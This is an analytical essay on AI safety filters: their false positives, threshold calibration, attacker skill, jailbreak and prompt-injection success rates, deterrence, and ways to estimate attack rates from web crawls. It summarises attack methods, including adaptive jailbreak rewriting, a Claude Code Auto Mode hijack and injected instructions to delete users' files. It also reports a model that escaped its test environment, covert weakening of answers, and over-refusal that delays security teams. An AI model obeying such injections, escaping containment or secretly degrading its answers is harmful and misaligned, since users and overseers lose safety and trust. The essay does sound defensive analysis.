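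According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company wanted such a safeguard because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable protections. A statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) explains why Anthropic hid it. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives.

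That reasoning is based on the number of false positives and leaves out how much harm each one does. Someone who gets a visible fallback can rephrase the request, try another model or complain, but someone who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it. The harm also extends well beyond 0.03% of traffic, because users whom the filter never touches can't tell whether a poor answer is an ordinary mistake.

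Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected objections to the policy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. No improvement to the filter would answer Howard's objection, because he disputes that blocking these requests prevents harm.

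Lambert was more tolerant of the visible filters. In his Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he describes them as frustrating but intellectually consistent and within Anthropic's rights.

Within days, Anthropic apologized, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and switched flagged AI development requests to the same visible fallback as biology and cybersecurity. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Under the cost rule, this can still be an improvement, because a larger number of errors can do less total harm if each one is much less harmful. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the category altogether.

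### The security researchers' complaint

People who defend computer systems make some of the strongest criticisms of the visible filters. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that every refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, which analysts don't have time for during a live attack. Attackers can work with far fewer restrictions by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

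Bianco's main example is a July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Bianco doesn't say which cloud model refused, so the incident isn't direct evidence about Fable, but it does show that a single false positive can delay the response to a security breach.

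The complaint affects both costs in the rule. A false positive harms a security team far more than it harms the average user. And if attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere, blocking them prevents little harm, so the threshold should be higher. Anthropic agrees with the second point for ordinary vulnerabilities, which is why it tries to block only those that other widely available models can't find. The two sides disagree about the size of Fable's lead. Bianco says open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. The lead can shrink as other models improve, so a threshold that was right at launch may become too strict even if the filter and its traffic stay the same.

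A single threshold can't satisfy both a security team and a cautious operator. Anthropic partly addresses this with programs that give verified professionals looser filters.

### The August biology update

Fable launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, because the model had become much better at real scientific work and well-resourced attackers might seek its help with risky research.

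In biology, dangerous and legitimate requests can also look alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. Researchers and attackers might be about equally likely to ask for help with such work, so a request for it would have a likelihood ratio near 1. The decision to flag it would then depend almost entirely on the attack rate and the costs of the two errors. Anthropic judged that a miss could be catastrophic, and it says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

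On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. To make the update, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then generated training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier. Users could now ask Fable to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, and clinicians could get more help with their work. Dual-use research requests still fell back, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

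Anthropic attributes the change to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones, and says it checked that the new version still generally flags the dangerous ones. It doesn't give detection rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell whether the update let more attacks through. Still, an 85% cut within two months suggests that much of the original burden on users came from a hastily drawn boundary and wasn't necessary for safety.

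### Why a threshold misfires on different text

To get a false positive rate of 1%, an operator can score a collection of harmless items and set the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. On another collection of harmless items, the same threshold may flag a much larger or smaller share. Security tutorials, for example, contain more attack-like phrases than holiday emails, so a detector will tend to give them higher scores.

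Strict thresholds are the most fragile because they depend on the few highest scores. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 0.1%. If a new source of text raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold will flag 1.8% of harmless items, about eighteen times as many.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* tested what happens when a threshold chosen on one dataset is applied to others. The researchers trained detectors on a mix of public jailbreak and injection data and chose each detector's threshold on held-out items from the same mix. They then tested the detectors, with thresholds fixed, on more of that mix and on three other collections: one that paired harmful requests with ordinary instructions, one that paired injections with harmless text containing attack-like words, and a larger injection benchmark.

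The table compares two of the detectors. RoBERTa is a small language model that the researchers trained as a classifier. The other is a simpler classifier that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarizing a text's meaning. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless items. Unlike AUC, it depends on the frozen threshold.

| Test data | RoBERTa macro-F1 | RoBERTa AUC | Embedding macro-F1 | Embedding AUC |
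|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as training | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Injections and attack-like harmless text | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Larger injection benchmark | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

RoBERTa's AUC fell on all three new collections, so part of its decline came from getting worse at ranking attacks above harmless items, which no new threshold can repair. The last row suggests that its threshold was also in the wrong place, because RoBERTa ranked items better than the embedding classifier there but scored worse when each detector used its frozen threshold. The researchers suspect that poorly calibrated scores largely caused this, though they didn't test it directly.

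The data used to set the thresholds was a poor guide to live traffic. It contained 108 attacks and only 41 harmless items, which is too few to set a 1% threshold. An operator whose traffic is almost entirely harmless would also want a very different balance of errors.

The study also reports detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, for which the researchers reset the threshold on each test collection. Resetting kept the false positive rate at 1%, but RoBERTa's detection rate still fell from 55% on the original mix to 44% on the first new collection and about 11% and 10% on the other two.

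An operator should therefore set thresholds using harmless text from the place where the filter will run, and set them separately for sources as different as chat, email and code. This takes little labeling when attacks are rare. If only 8 items in a million are attacks, the share of all traffic that the filter flags almost equals its false positive rate. A filter with a 0.1% rate would flag about 100 of 100,000 items, which is enough to measure the rate to within about 20%. Measuring the detection rate still requires labeled attacks.

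### Recalibrating when the attack rate changes

When the attack rate rises tenfold, the likelihood-ratio cut-off falls to about a tenth of its old value. To apply this, the operator needs to know what likelihood ratio each score corresponds to.

Many detectors produce a score that is meant to be the probability of an attack. That probability depends on the share of attacks in the training data. If half of the training items were attacks and the scores are accurate, a score of s corresponds to a likelihood ratio of s / (1 − s). For any other share, the operator gets the likelihood ratio by dividing s / (1 − s) by the odds of an attack in the training data. The table shows the thresholds for a detector whose training data was half attacks, again with a miss 10,000 times as costly as a false positive.

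| Attack rate | Likelihood-ratio cut-off | Score threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.99 |

The operator can make these changes without retraining the filter. The same table also applies when the harm from an error changes. If the operator replaces a refusal with a fallback that burdens harmless users a tenth as much, the threshold moves up one row.

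Real scores are often too confident to use this way. PromptGuard's threshold of 0.99988 would correspond to a likelihood ratio of more than 8,000 if its scores were accurate and half its training items had been attacks. In the tests by Jacob and colleagues, attacks were only about 12 times as likely as harmless items to score above that threshold.

An operator can correct the scores using labeled items from its own traffic. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of each score's odds by a constant, chosen so that the corrected probabilities match how often attacks occur. A more direct method sorts labeled items into score bands and divides the share of attacks in each band by the share of harmless items. This requires a large sample of harmless items, because very few of them score in the highest bands.

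These adjustments assume that attacks change in frequency but not in form, which may not hold when a surge comes from a new template. Lowering the threshold could then flag many more harmless items and still miss the new attacks, so the operator should score some examples of them first.

An attacker could also manipulate automatic adjustment by sending thousands of obvious attacks to lower the threshold and make the filter block ordinary users. Operators can reduce this risk by limiting how far the threshold can move without a person's approval.

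## How attacker skill changes what a filter catches

The calculations so far use a single detection rate for each filter, such as PromptShield's 65.3%. Each rate is an average over the attacks used in testing. The same filter might stop nearly everyone who copies a jailbreak from a forum but almost nobody who spends a week studying the filter.

### What makes an attacker skilled

Attacker skill combines expertise, tools, time, number of attempts and knowledge of the defense. Some attackers don't know that a filter exists, while others have a copy to practice on. Operators can also accidentally show an attacker which defense to work on next, if a filter's block looks different from the model's own refusal.

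An attacker's attempts and time are separate resources, since a script can send a thousand prompts in an hour while an expert may spend a day preparing one. Tools can replace much of the human work. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with prompts that an uncensored open-weight model wrote without a human expert's help.

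Attacker skill includes knowledge of the subject as well as the ability to carry out the attack. Someone who gets a model to describe a dangerous experiment still has to judge whether the answer is right. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

An attacker's expertise, tools, number of attempts and access to the filter's scores can partly replace one another, so a free tool could turn thousands of novices into fairly capable attackers overnight. Operators can limit attempts and keep scores private, but they have little influence over attackers' tools or expertise.

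### Averaging over the attack mix

A filter's detection rate depends on the attacker. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran ten published jailbreak techniques and checked whether six filters flagged the prompts or the answers. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, OpenAI's moderation filter missed none of the prompts made with one technique but 47% of those made with another. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, missed none of the first set and 21% of the second.

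An operator's overall detection rate is the average of these separate rates, weighted by each group's share of the attacks:

overall detection = (share of group 1 × its detection rate) + (share of group 2 × its detection rate) + …

Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks by novices and 10% of attacks by experts, and novices make 99% of the attacks.

| | Attacks | Caught | Missed | Detection rate |
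|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 9,900 | 9,405 | 495 | 95% |
| Experts | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| All attackers | 10,000 | 9,415 | 585 | 94% |

The filter's overall catch rate is high even though it misses nine in ten expert attacks. If an expert's attack does 100 times as much harm as a novice's, the filter prevents only about 52% of the harm.

Operators who rely on the average can also prioritize the wrong improvement. Raising novice detection from 95% to 99% would lift the overall rate to 98%, while raising expert detection from 10% to 50% would lift it by less than half a percentage point. Yet the improvement against experts would prevent about ten times as much harm under the same assumption.

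The detection rate also depends on whether it is measured per attacker or per message. Suppose experts make up 1% of attackers and send a hundred messages each, while each novice gives up after two. The experts then send about a third of the attack messages, and detection per message falls to about 66%, though neither the filter nor the attackers have changed.

### Attackers who reuse published attacks

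Most published jailbreaks are designed to overcome the refusals of a model that has no filter. Xin and colleagues found that at least one of their filters could detect nearly all of the techniques they tested. One technique, which its inventors call "adaptive", adjusts to the target model, but most of the filters caught it easily, probably because nobody had adjusted it to the filters.

The filters that caught the most attacks also flagged many harmless prompts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, missed fewer than 10% of the prompts from every technique but flagged 14% of harmless prompts. PromptGuard missed almost nothing in most tests, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so its high detection rate doesn't show that it can distinguish attacks from harmless prompts. Jacob and colleagues had measured a false positive rate of only 2.9% for PromptGuard on their own data. Xin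 and colleagues made their test harder by choosing harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones, but a rate of 100% suggests that PromptGuard was also treating ordinary instructions as attacks.

A filter can also fail completely against unsophisticated attackers. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord. One defense they tested, a perplexity filter, flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It flagged none of 3,000 records.

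Those records contain only 100 different attack texts, tested across six target models and five thresholds. Even so, with zero detections in 100, a true detection rate above 3% is unlikely for prompts of this kind. In the original evaluation of the perplexity filter, nearly 90% of the strings produced by one computer-search attack had a perplexity above 1,000, far outside the range of ordinary writing. The filter missed the forum prompts because they were written in fluent English.

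What counts as a skilled attack therefore depends on the filter. This filter catches the computer-search attack but misses a prompt copied from Reddit, even though the search takes more technical knowledge. An operator who ranked attackers by technical knowledge alone would mispredict which of the two gets through.

Pratap and colleagues also tested a monitor that scores the whole conversation after each turn. It caught 12% of successful jailbreaks and flagged 15% of other conversations, so a flagged conversation was slightly less likely than an unflagged one to contain a successful jailbreak. The monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues had to supply part of the decision rule, which may explain some of the gap, but they also used subtler attacks in which each message looked harmless.

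### Attackers who adjust

Franco compared fixed and adaptive attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
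| Repeated rewriting guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Against Opus 4.8, the adaptive attack succeeded about 50 times as often as the templates. Some of that gap exists because an adaptive search could send several prompts and still count as one attempt. The tests also left out safeguards that an operator might add around the model, so the rates describe the models more than a full pipeline.

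The results also show why a single robustness score can mislead. Fable 5 almost always resisted a single persuasive rewrite, while the newer Fable 5.1 was nearly as vulnerable to one as to a full search. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. But a stronger attacker shouldn't lower the success rate in any category, and adaptive attacks on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

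Much of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive attack came from not replying. It returned nothing to 44% of the prompts in the two attack types that all three models faced. When it did reply, the adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time, close to the 10.1% for Opus 4.8. An operator who relaxed whatever caused the empty replies could lose most of that protection.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. It tested two systems released six months apart with requests about biological misuse. Experts needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to break the later one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

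An operator can compare the expert hours needed to find a jailbreak with what an attacker stands to gain, but those hours measure the effort of the first person to find it. The earlier system was jailbroken in 10 minutes because a publicly known technique already worked on it. If someone published the jailbreak that took 7 hours, other attackers could also need only minutes to use it until the operator fixed it. The 7-hour figure also applies only to biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily. The institute often found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas.

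A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to attack. In one of the institute's public competitions, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in attack success rates between models. Greater capability can even help an attacker if the model can read a language or code that a weaker filter can't.

Anthropic tested its browser agent against an automated prompt-injection attacker that tries and combines known techniques. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The old safeguards stopped only about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the improved ones stopped more than 80%. Since Anthropic built both the attacker and the safeguards, an outsider with a new technique might do better.

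The choice of attacks also matters when a developer trains a model to attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's attacker model wrote direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of them. It failed on 3.77% of OpenAI's prompt-injection tests.

Even a perfect score applies only to the attacks in the test. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison quotes the result that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode, a setting that lets Claude Code run tools without asking the user. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later hijacked Opus 5 in Auto Mode in 60% to 80%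 of runs.

Both results can be correct. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger's attack was not in the test set. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If 4% of similar scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 72 would still have about a 5% chance of including no vulnerable ones. The test gives no such bound for an attack unlike any of the 72.

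Rehberger's figure is also imprecise. He ran three variants five times each, and three successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. He called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. They show that the attack works, but they can't be used to estimate how often attackers in general would succeed.

### Success after many attempts

If each attempt has the same chance s of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

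1 − (1 − s)^n

If a filter catches 95% of attacks and the model complies with a fifth of those it misses, each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. Despite the filter's high detection rate, an attacker then has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 63% chance within 100.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong injection attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the success rate of the first attempt.

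| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula fits fairly well at 10 attempts but badly at 100, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose the attacks have no chance in 37% of scenarios and a 7.5% chance per attempt in the rest. They would succeed 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100, which almost exactly matches the measured rates. If that were the whole explanation, more attempts of the same kind would achieve nothing. But three data points are too few to rule out a slow continued rise, and a different attacker might succeed in the scenarios where these attacks failed.

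VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, success within 200 would have been almost certain. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%, but an attacker who can make that many attempts would still succeed more often than not. In a coding environment, injections against the same model succeeded 0% of the time.

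The newest models do much better on Gray Swan's tests. According to The Decoder, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external prompt-injection benchmark. If attempts were independent, a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts would rise to about 13% within 100. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that this estimate could be too high for the same attackers, because they break the easiest targets first.

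Franco also found that about half of the successful adaptive searches against Fable 5 succeeded at the first of only three steps.

Human experts learn from failure, so their later attempts can be more likely to succeed than their earlier ones. The expert in the UK AI Security Institute's test worked for more than 7 hours before having a jailbreak that reliably extracted answers. The average success rate over those hours would be low, but it would barely help predict whether the attacker's next request would succeed.

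A long run of failed attacks is weak evidence of how a system will hold up against a more skilled attacker. Willison (2026) describes an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. If those attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt for similar attackers is probably below 0.05%. Even at that rate, 1,400 attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. Willison says the failed attempts don't guarantee that later ones will fail, and advises against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

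### When detection deters attackers

Attackers can also decide that an attack isn't worth the risk. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) models this as a game in which a company decides which users to investigate and a hacker decides whether to attack. In this model, a detector benefits the company only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value, which depends on what the hacker gains from an attack and loses if caught.

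In a simplified model, an attacker gains 1 from each attack and loses 4 if caught, so attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is below 25%. The operator loses 1 on each review and saves 50 if it finds an attack, so an item is worth reviewing when it has more than a 2% chance of being an attack.

Without a filter, the operator ends up reviewing a random 25% of items, and 2% of items are attacks. If the operator reviewed more, attackers would stay away and the reviews would be wasted. If it reviewed less, attacks would increase until more reviews were worthwhile.

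Adding a filter that catches 65% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items lets the operator stop reviewing unflagged items and review only about 38% of flagged ones. Each attack still has a 25% chance of getting caught. Attacks can increase only until they make up 2% of flagged items, because after that the operator would review more. The attack rate therefore settles at about 3 in 10,000. Each attack is no more likely to get caught than before, so the benefit comes from deterring attacks.

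If the filter catches only 10% of attacks, reviewing every flagged item isn't enough to deter anyone. The operator also has to review some unflagged items, which is worthwhile only if at least 2% of them are attacks. Because the filter has already removed some attacks from that group, the overall attack rate has to reach about 2.2% for those reviews to make sense. The operator therefore faces more attacks than it did without a filter, and it is worse off if reviews undo only part of the harm, as is often the case once an attacker has received an answer.

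Lowering the threshold can solve this problem. If the same filter could catch 30% of attacks while flagging 5% of harmless items, the attack rate would fall to about 0.3%. Cavusoglu and colleagues showed that a detector never makes a company worse off if it is set correctly for the attackers the company faces. The threshold rule in the previous section treats the attack rate as fixed, so it would not account for the drop in attacks that comes from flagging more.

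The model assumes that attackers know their chances and have something to lose, which is not true of many people who attack language models. A ban does little to deter someone who can open a new account for free, and someone who hides instructions in a web page may have no account with the operator at all. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, the critical detection rate is above 100%, so the risk of punishment can't deter the attacker, however good the filter is.

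A filter can still discourage such attackers by making success more expensive. In Anthropic's browser test, reducing the success rate from 7.6% to 1.4% would raise the average number of attempts needed from about 13 to 71, if attempts were independent. Franco, a researcher, abandoned one set of attacks on Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

Some attackers discouraged by a filter move to other systems. The UK AI Security Institute found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that users can easily remove the refusals of open-weight models. An operator may therefore see fewer attacks while the total harm stays much the same. Attackers can also practice on other models and then return. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of successful attacks on agents also worked on other models, so an operator may see only the finished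 attack, not the failed attempts before it.

Deterrence can also make a filter look worse to an operator who tracks only the detection rate. If 90% of the novices in the earlier table give up and all of the experts stay, the overall detection rate falls from 94% to 87%, but the number of missed attacks also falls, from 585 to about 140.

### Do adaptive attackers make filters pointless?

Filters would be pointless if all three claims in a common argument against them were true: adaptive attackers can beat every filter, these are the attackers who matter, and a filter they can beat prevents no harm.

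There is good evidence that skilled attackers can beat nearly everything they have time to study. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. Dziemian (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 injection attempts against 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. Zou describes an earlier competition in which attackers broke all 50 agents tested, with about one policy violation every 25 chats. These results don't prove that an unbeatable filter is impossible, but an operator would be unwise to plan on having one.

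Whether only adaptive attackers matter depends on the harm. For spam or abusive text, a thousand novices can do more damage than one expert, and filters stop many of the published techniques that novices copy. For a biological weapon, one capable attacker could matter more than all the others combined. But someone who can jailbreak a model may lack the scientific knowledge to use the answer, and a filter can stop someone who has that knowledge but is poor at jailbreaking.

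A filter can prevent harm even if attackers can beat it. If attempts are independent, an attacker limited to 10 would succeed at least once about 55% of the time at a 7.6% success rate per attempt, but 13% of the time at 1.4%. With 1,000 attempts, success would be almost certain at either rate. The filter makes little difference if attempts are free, unlimited and unnoticed, but operators can change those conditions, for example by limiting how fast people send requests or suspending accounts that keep triggering the filter.

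Delay can also be valuable, even if every attacker eventually succeeds, but only if defenders use the time, for example to fix vulnerable software or prepare for misuse. The UK AI Security Institute calls the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious users getting practical access to it an "adaptation buffer". The institute put the gap between closed and open models at four to eight months, so strong filters on closed models may delay misuse by only months.

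The argument against relying on a filter alone is much stronger when the harm is irreversible. Anthropic told Rehberger that Auto Mode was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, that its classifier was "best-effort" and "not a security guarantee". The Next Web reports that Rehberger instead recommends running coding agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access, which limits the damage when an injection gets past the filter.

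## Estimating how often attacks come and how skilled they are

An operator needs some idea of the attack rate to choose a threshold, and some idea of how skilled the attackers are to judge how much harm its filter prevents. The alarm log doesn't show either directly, because it includes false alarms and omits every attack the filter missed. The operator has to correct for both errors.

### From alarms to an attack rate

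Suppose a filter flags 0.15% of traffic, or 1,500 items in a million. Call this flagged share q, and keep r for the attack rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. As in Bayes' rule, the flagged items are the real alarms plus the false ones:

q = r × d + (1 − r) × f

Rearranging gives the attack rate:

r = (q − f) / (d − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The table applies it to the 0.15% flagged share, with a detection rate of 65%.

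| False positive rate | Estimated attack rate | Attacks per million items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.077% | 770 |
| 0.14% | 0.015% | 154 |
| 0.16% | −0.015% | Impossible |

Raising the false positive rate by 0.04 percentage points cuts the estimate to a fifth. When most alarms are false, the numerator is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a slight error in either has a large effect. A negative estimate usually means that the operator measured the false positive rate on text that sets off the filter more often than real traffic does.

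Measuring a false positive rate of 0.10% to within 0.01 points takes nearly 400,000 harmless items. Even then, the estimated attack rate could be from 0.062% to 0.092%. The operator also can't use the shortcut from the section on thresholds, which treats the flagged share of all traffic as the false positive rate, because that makes q equal to f and the formula then always gives an attack rate of zero.

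Errors in the detection rate matter less, but they tend to push the estimate down. Operators measure detection on attacks they already know about, which are usually easier to catch. Suppose the filter catches 65% of ordinary attacks but only 5% of expert ones, and half of all attacks come from experts. Its average detection rate is then 35%, and the first row of the table should read 0.14% instead of 0.077%.

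The formula works better for measuring changes. If the flagged share rises from 0.15% to 0.20% while the filter's error rates stay the same, the attack rate has risen by about 0.077 percentage points, whether the false positive rate is 0.10% or 0.14%. A wave of harmless messages about jailbreaks would break that assumption by raising the false positive rate, so someone still has to read some of the flagged items.

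### Auditing a random sample

Operators who read items directly don't need to know the filter's error rates in advance. But if 7 items in 10,000 are attacks, a random sample of 2,300 would contain only one or two. They can get a better estimate by dividing traffic into bands by filter score, sampling each band separately and scaling up the results. Here is an invented audit of a million items.

| Score band | Items | Reviewed | Attacks found | Estimated attacks |
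|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 300 | 100 | 500 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Everything else | 978,500 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated total is 700 attacks, of which the filter caught 500, or 71%. The last row is the weakest part of this estimate, because finding no attacks in 1,000 items doesn't mean there are none in 978,500.

Statisticians handle this case with the rule of three. If a share p of the items are attacks, the chance that n random reviews find none is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 / n, so an operator who finds nothing in n reviews can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 3 / n. For 1,000 reviews the limit is 0.3%. At that limit, the last band would contain about 2,900 attacks, so the total could be as high as 3,600 and the filter's detection rate as low as 14%.

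Skilled attackers aim for low scores, so their attacks end up in the band the audit measures least accurately. Reducing the limit to 200 attacks would require reviewing about 15,000 low-scoring items and finding no attacks. Mislabeling one harmless item in this band as an attack would add almost 1,000 attacks to the estimate, so it is worth having a second person check every attack found there.

### Counting with two detectors

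Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An operator can do the same with two detectors, once reviewers have removed the false alarms from both. Suppose detector A finds 400 attacks, detector B finds 300, and 240 of these are the same attacks. B found 240 of A's 400, so its detection rate seems to be 60%. If its 300 attacks are 60% of the total, there are 500. In general:

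total attacks = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

This method, called capture–recapture, assumes that B is equally likely to find an attack whether or not A found it. Two text detectors trained on similar data will probably break that assumption. For example, 1,000 attacks might include 500 obvious ones and 500 subtle ones. A catches 80% of the obvious attacks, B catches 60%, and neither catches any subtle ones. If their errors on the obvious attacks are independent, A finds 400, B finds 300 and they share 240. The formula gives 500 again, which is half the true number.

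The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum when the same attacks are easy for both detectors to catch. If the detectors are good at catching different attacks, such as those in different languages, the small overlap makes the estimate too high. The assumption is more plausible when the two sources rely on different evidence. For example, an operator could compare the attacks a text filter caught with injections discovered because an agent tried to do something its user hadn't asked for, although the second source only includes attacks that at least partly worked.

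### Injections on the public web

The best published counts of prompt injections come from Common Crawl's monthly web archives. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts, and found 27,860 keyword matches. They confirmed 12,075 of these as injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is 8 pages in a million, the rate used earlier, and about 11 hosts in a million.

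These rates describe the archive, and an agent may encounter injections more or less often. At least 45% of the confirmed injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with each page, which browsers don't display. An agent whose tools discard the headers won't read those injections. Injections were also rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains in most categories, though some job-listing and shopping sites were exceptions. A shopping agent could easily face a very different attack rate from an agent that reads encyclopedia articles.

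The count is also a poor measure of how many new injections appear each month. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. Many injections are old text that nobody has removed, and an agent that revisits the same site will keep encountering the same one.

Khodayari and colleagues found 1,757 more hosts with injections by searching Censys and Shodan, two services that catalog internet-connected servers. That is six times as many hosts as Common Crawl yielded. These hosts can't improve the estimated rate, because the researchers retrieved only the servers that matched their keywords and so had no total to divide by. Capture–recapture, which estimates a population's size from the overlap between samples, would not help much either. The services find servers differently from a web crawler, so a small overlap would partly reflect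 differences in coverage.

In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google also searched Common Crawl, starting with common phrases such as "if you are an AI". A simple search had mostly turned up research papers, security articles and teaching material, so they used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match and assess whether it seemed out of place in the document. People then reviewed the results.

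The injections that remained included pranks, attempts to promote a business, and notes meant to keep AI agents away. One of those notes sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and others told the agent to delete the files on its user's machine. The team saw little sign of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025, and thought most of the people who wrote the injections were pranksters or were running experiments.

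Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But Google gives no absolute counts, so readers can't tell whether the increase is due to chance. It easily could be if the count rose from 25 to 33, but not if it rose from 2,500 to 3,300. Even a real rise might come from one person adding the same text to many pages.

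A newer study, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), scanned only the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl. Andrews did the work for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. Servers at 7,959 sites sent a header written for AI systems, but most of these headers only pointed to another resource, such as a file describing the site. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. An alarm on every header addressed to AI would be correct for only about one in 265 of the sites it flagged. Matching on header names alone would have been worse, because it would also have flagged 910 sites whose headers had nothing to do with AI.

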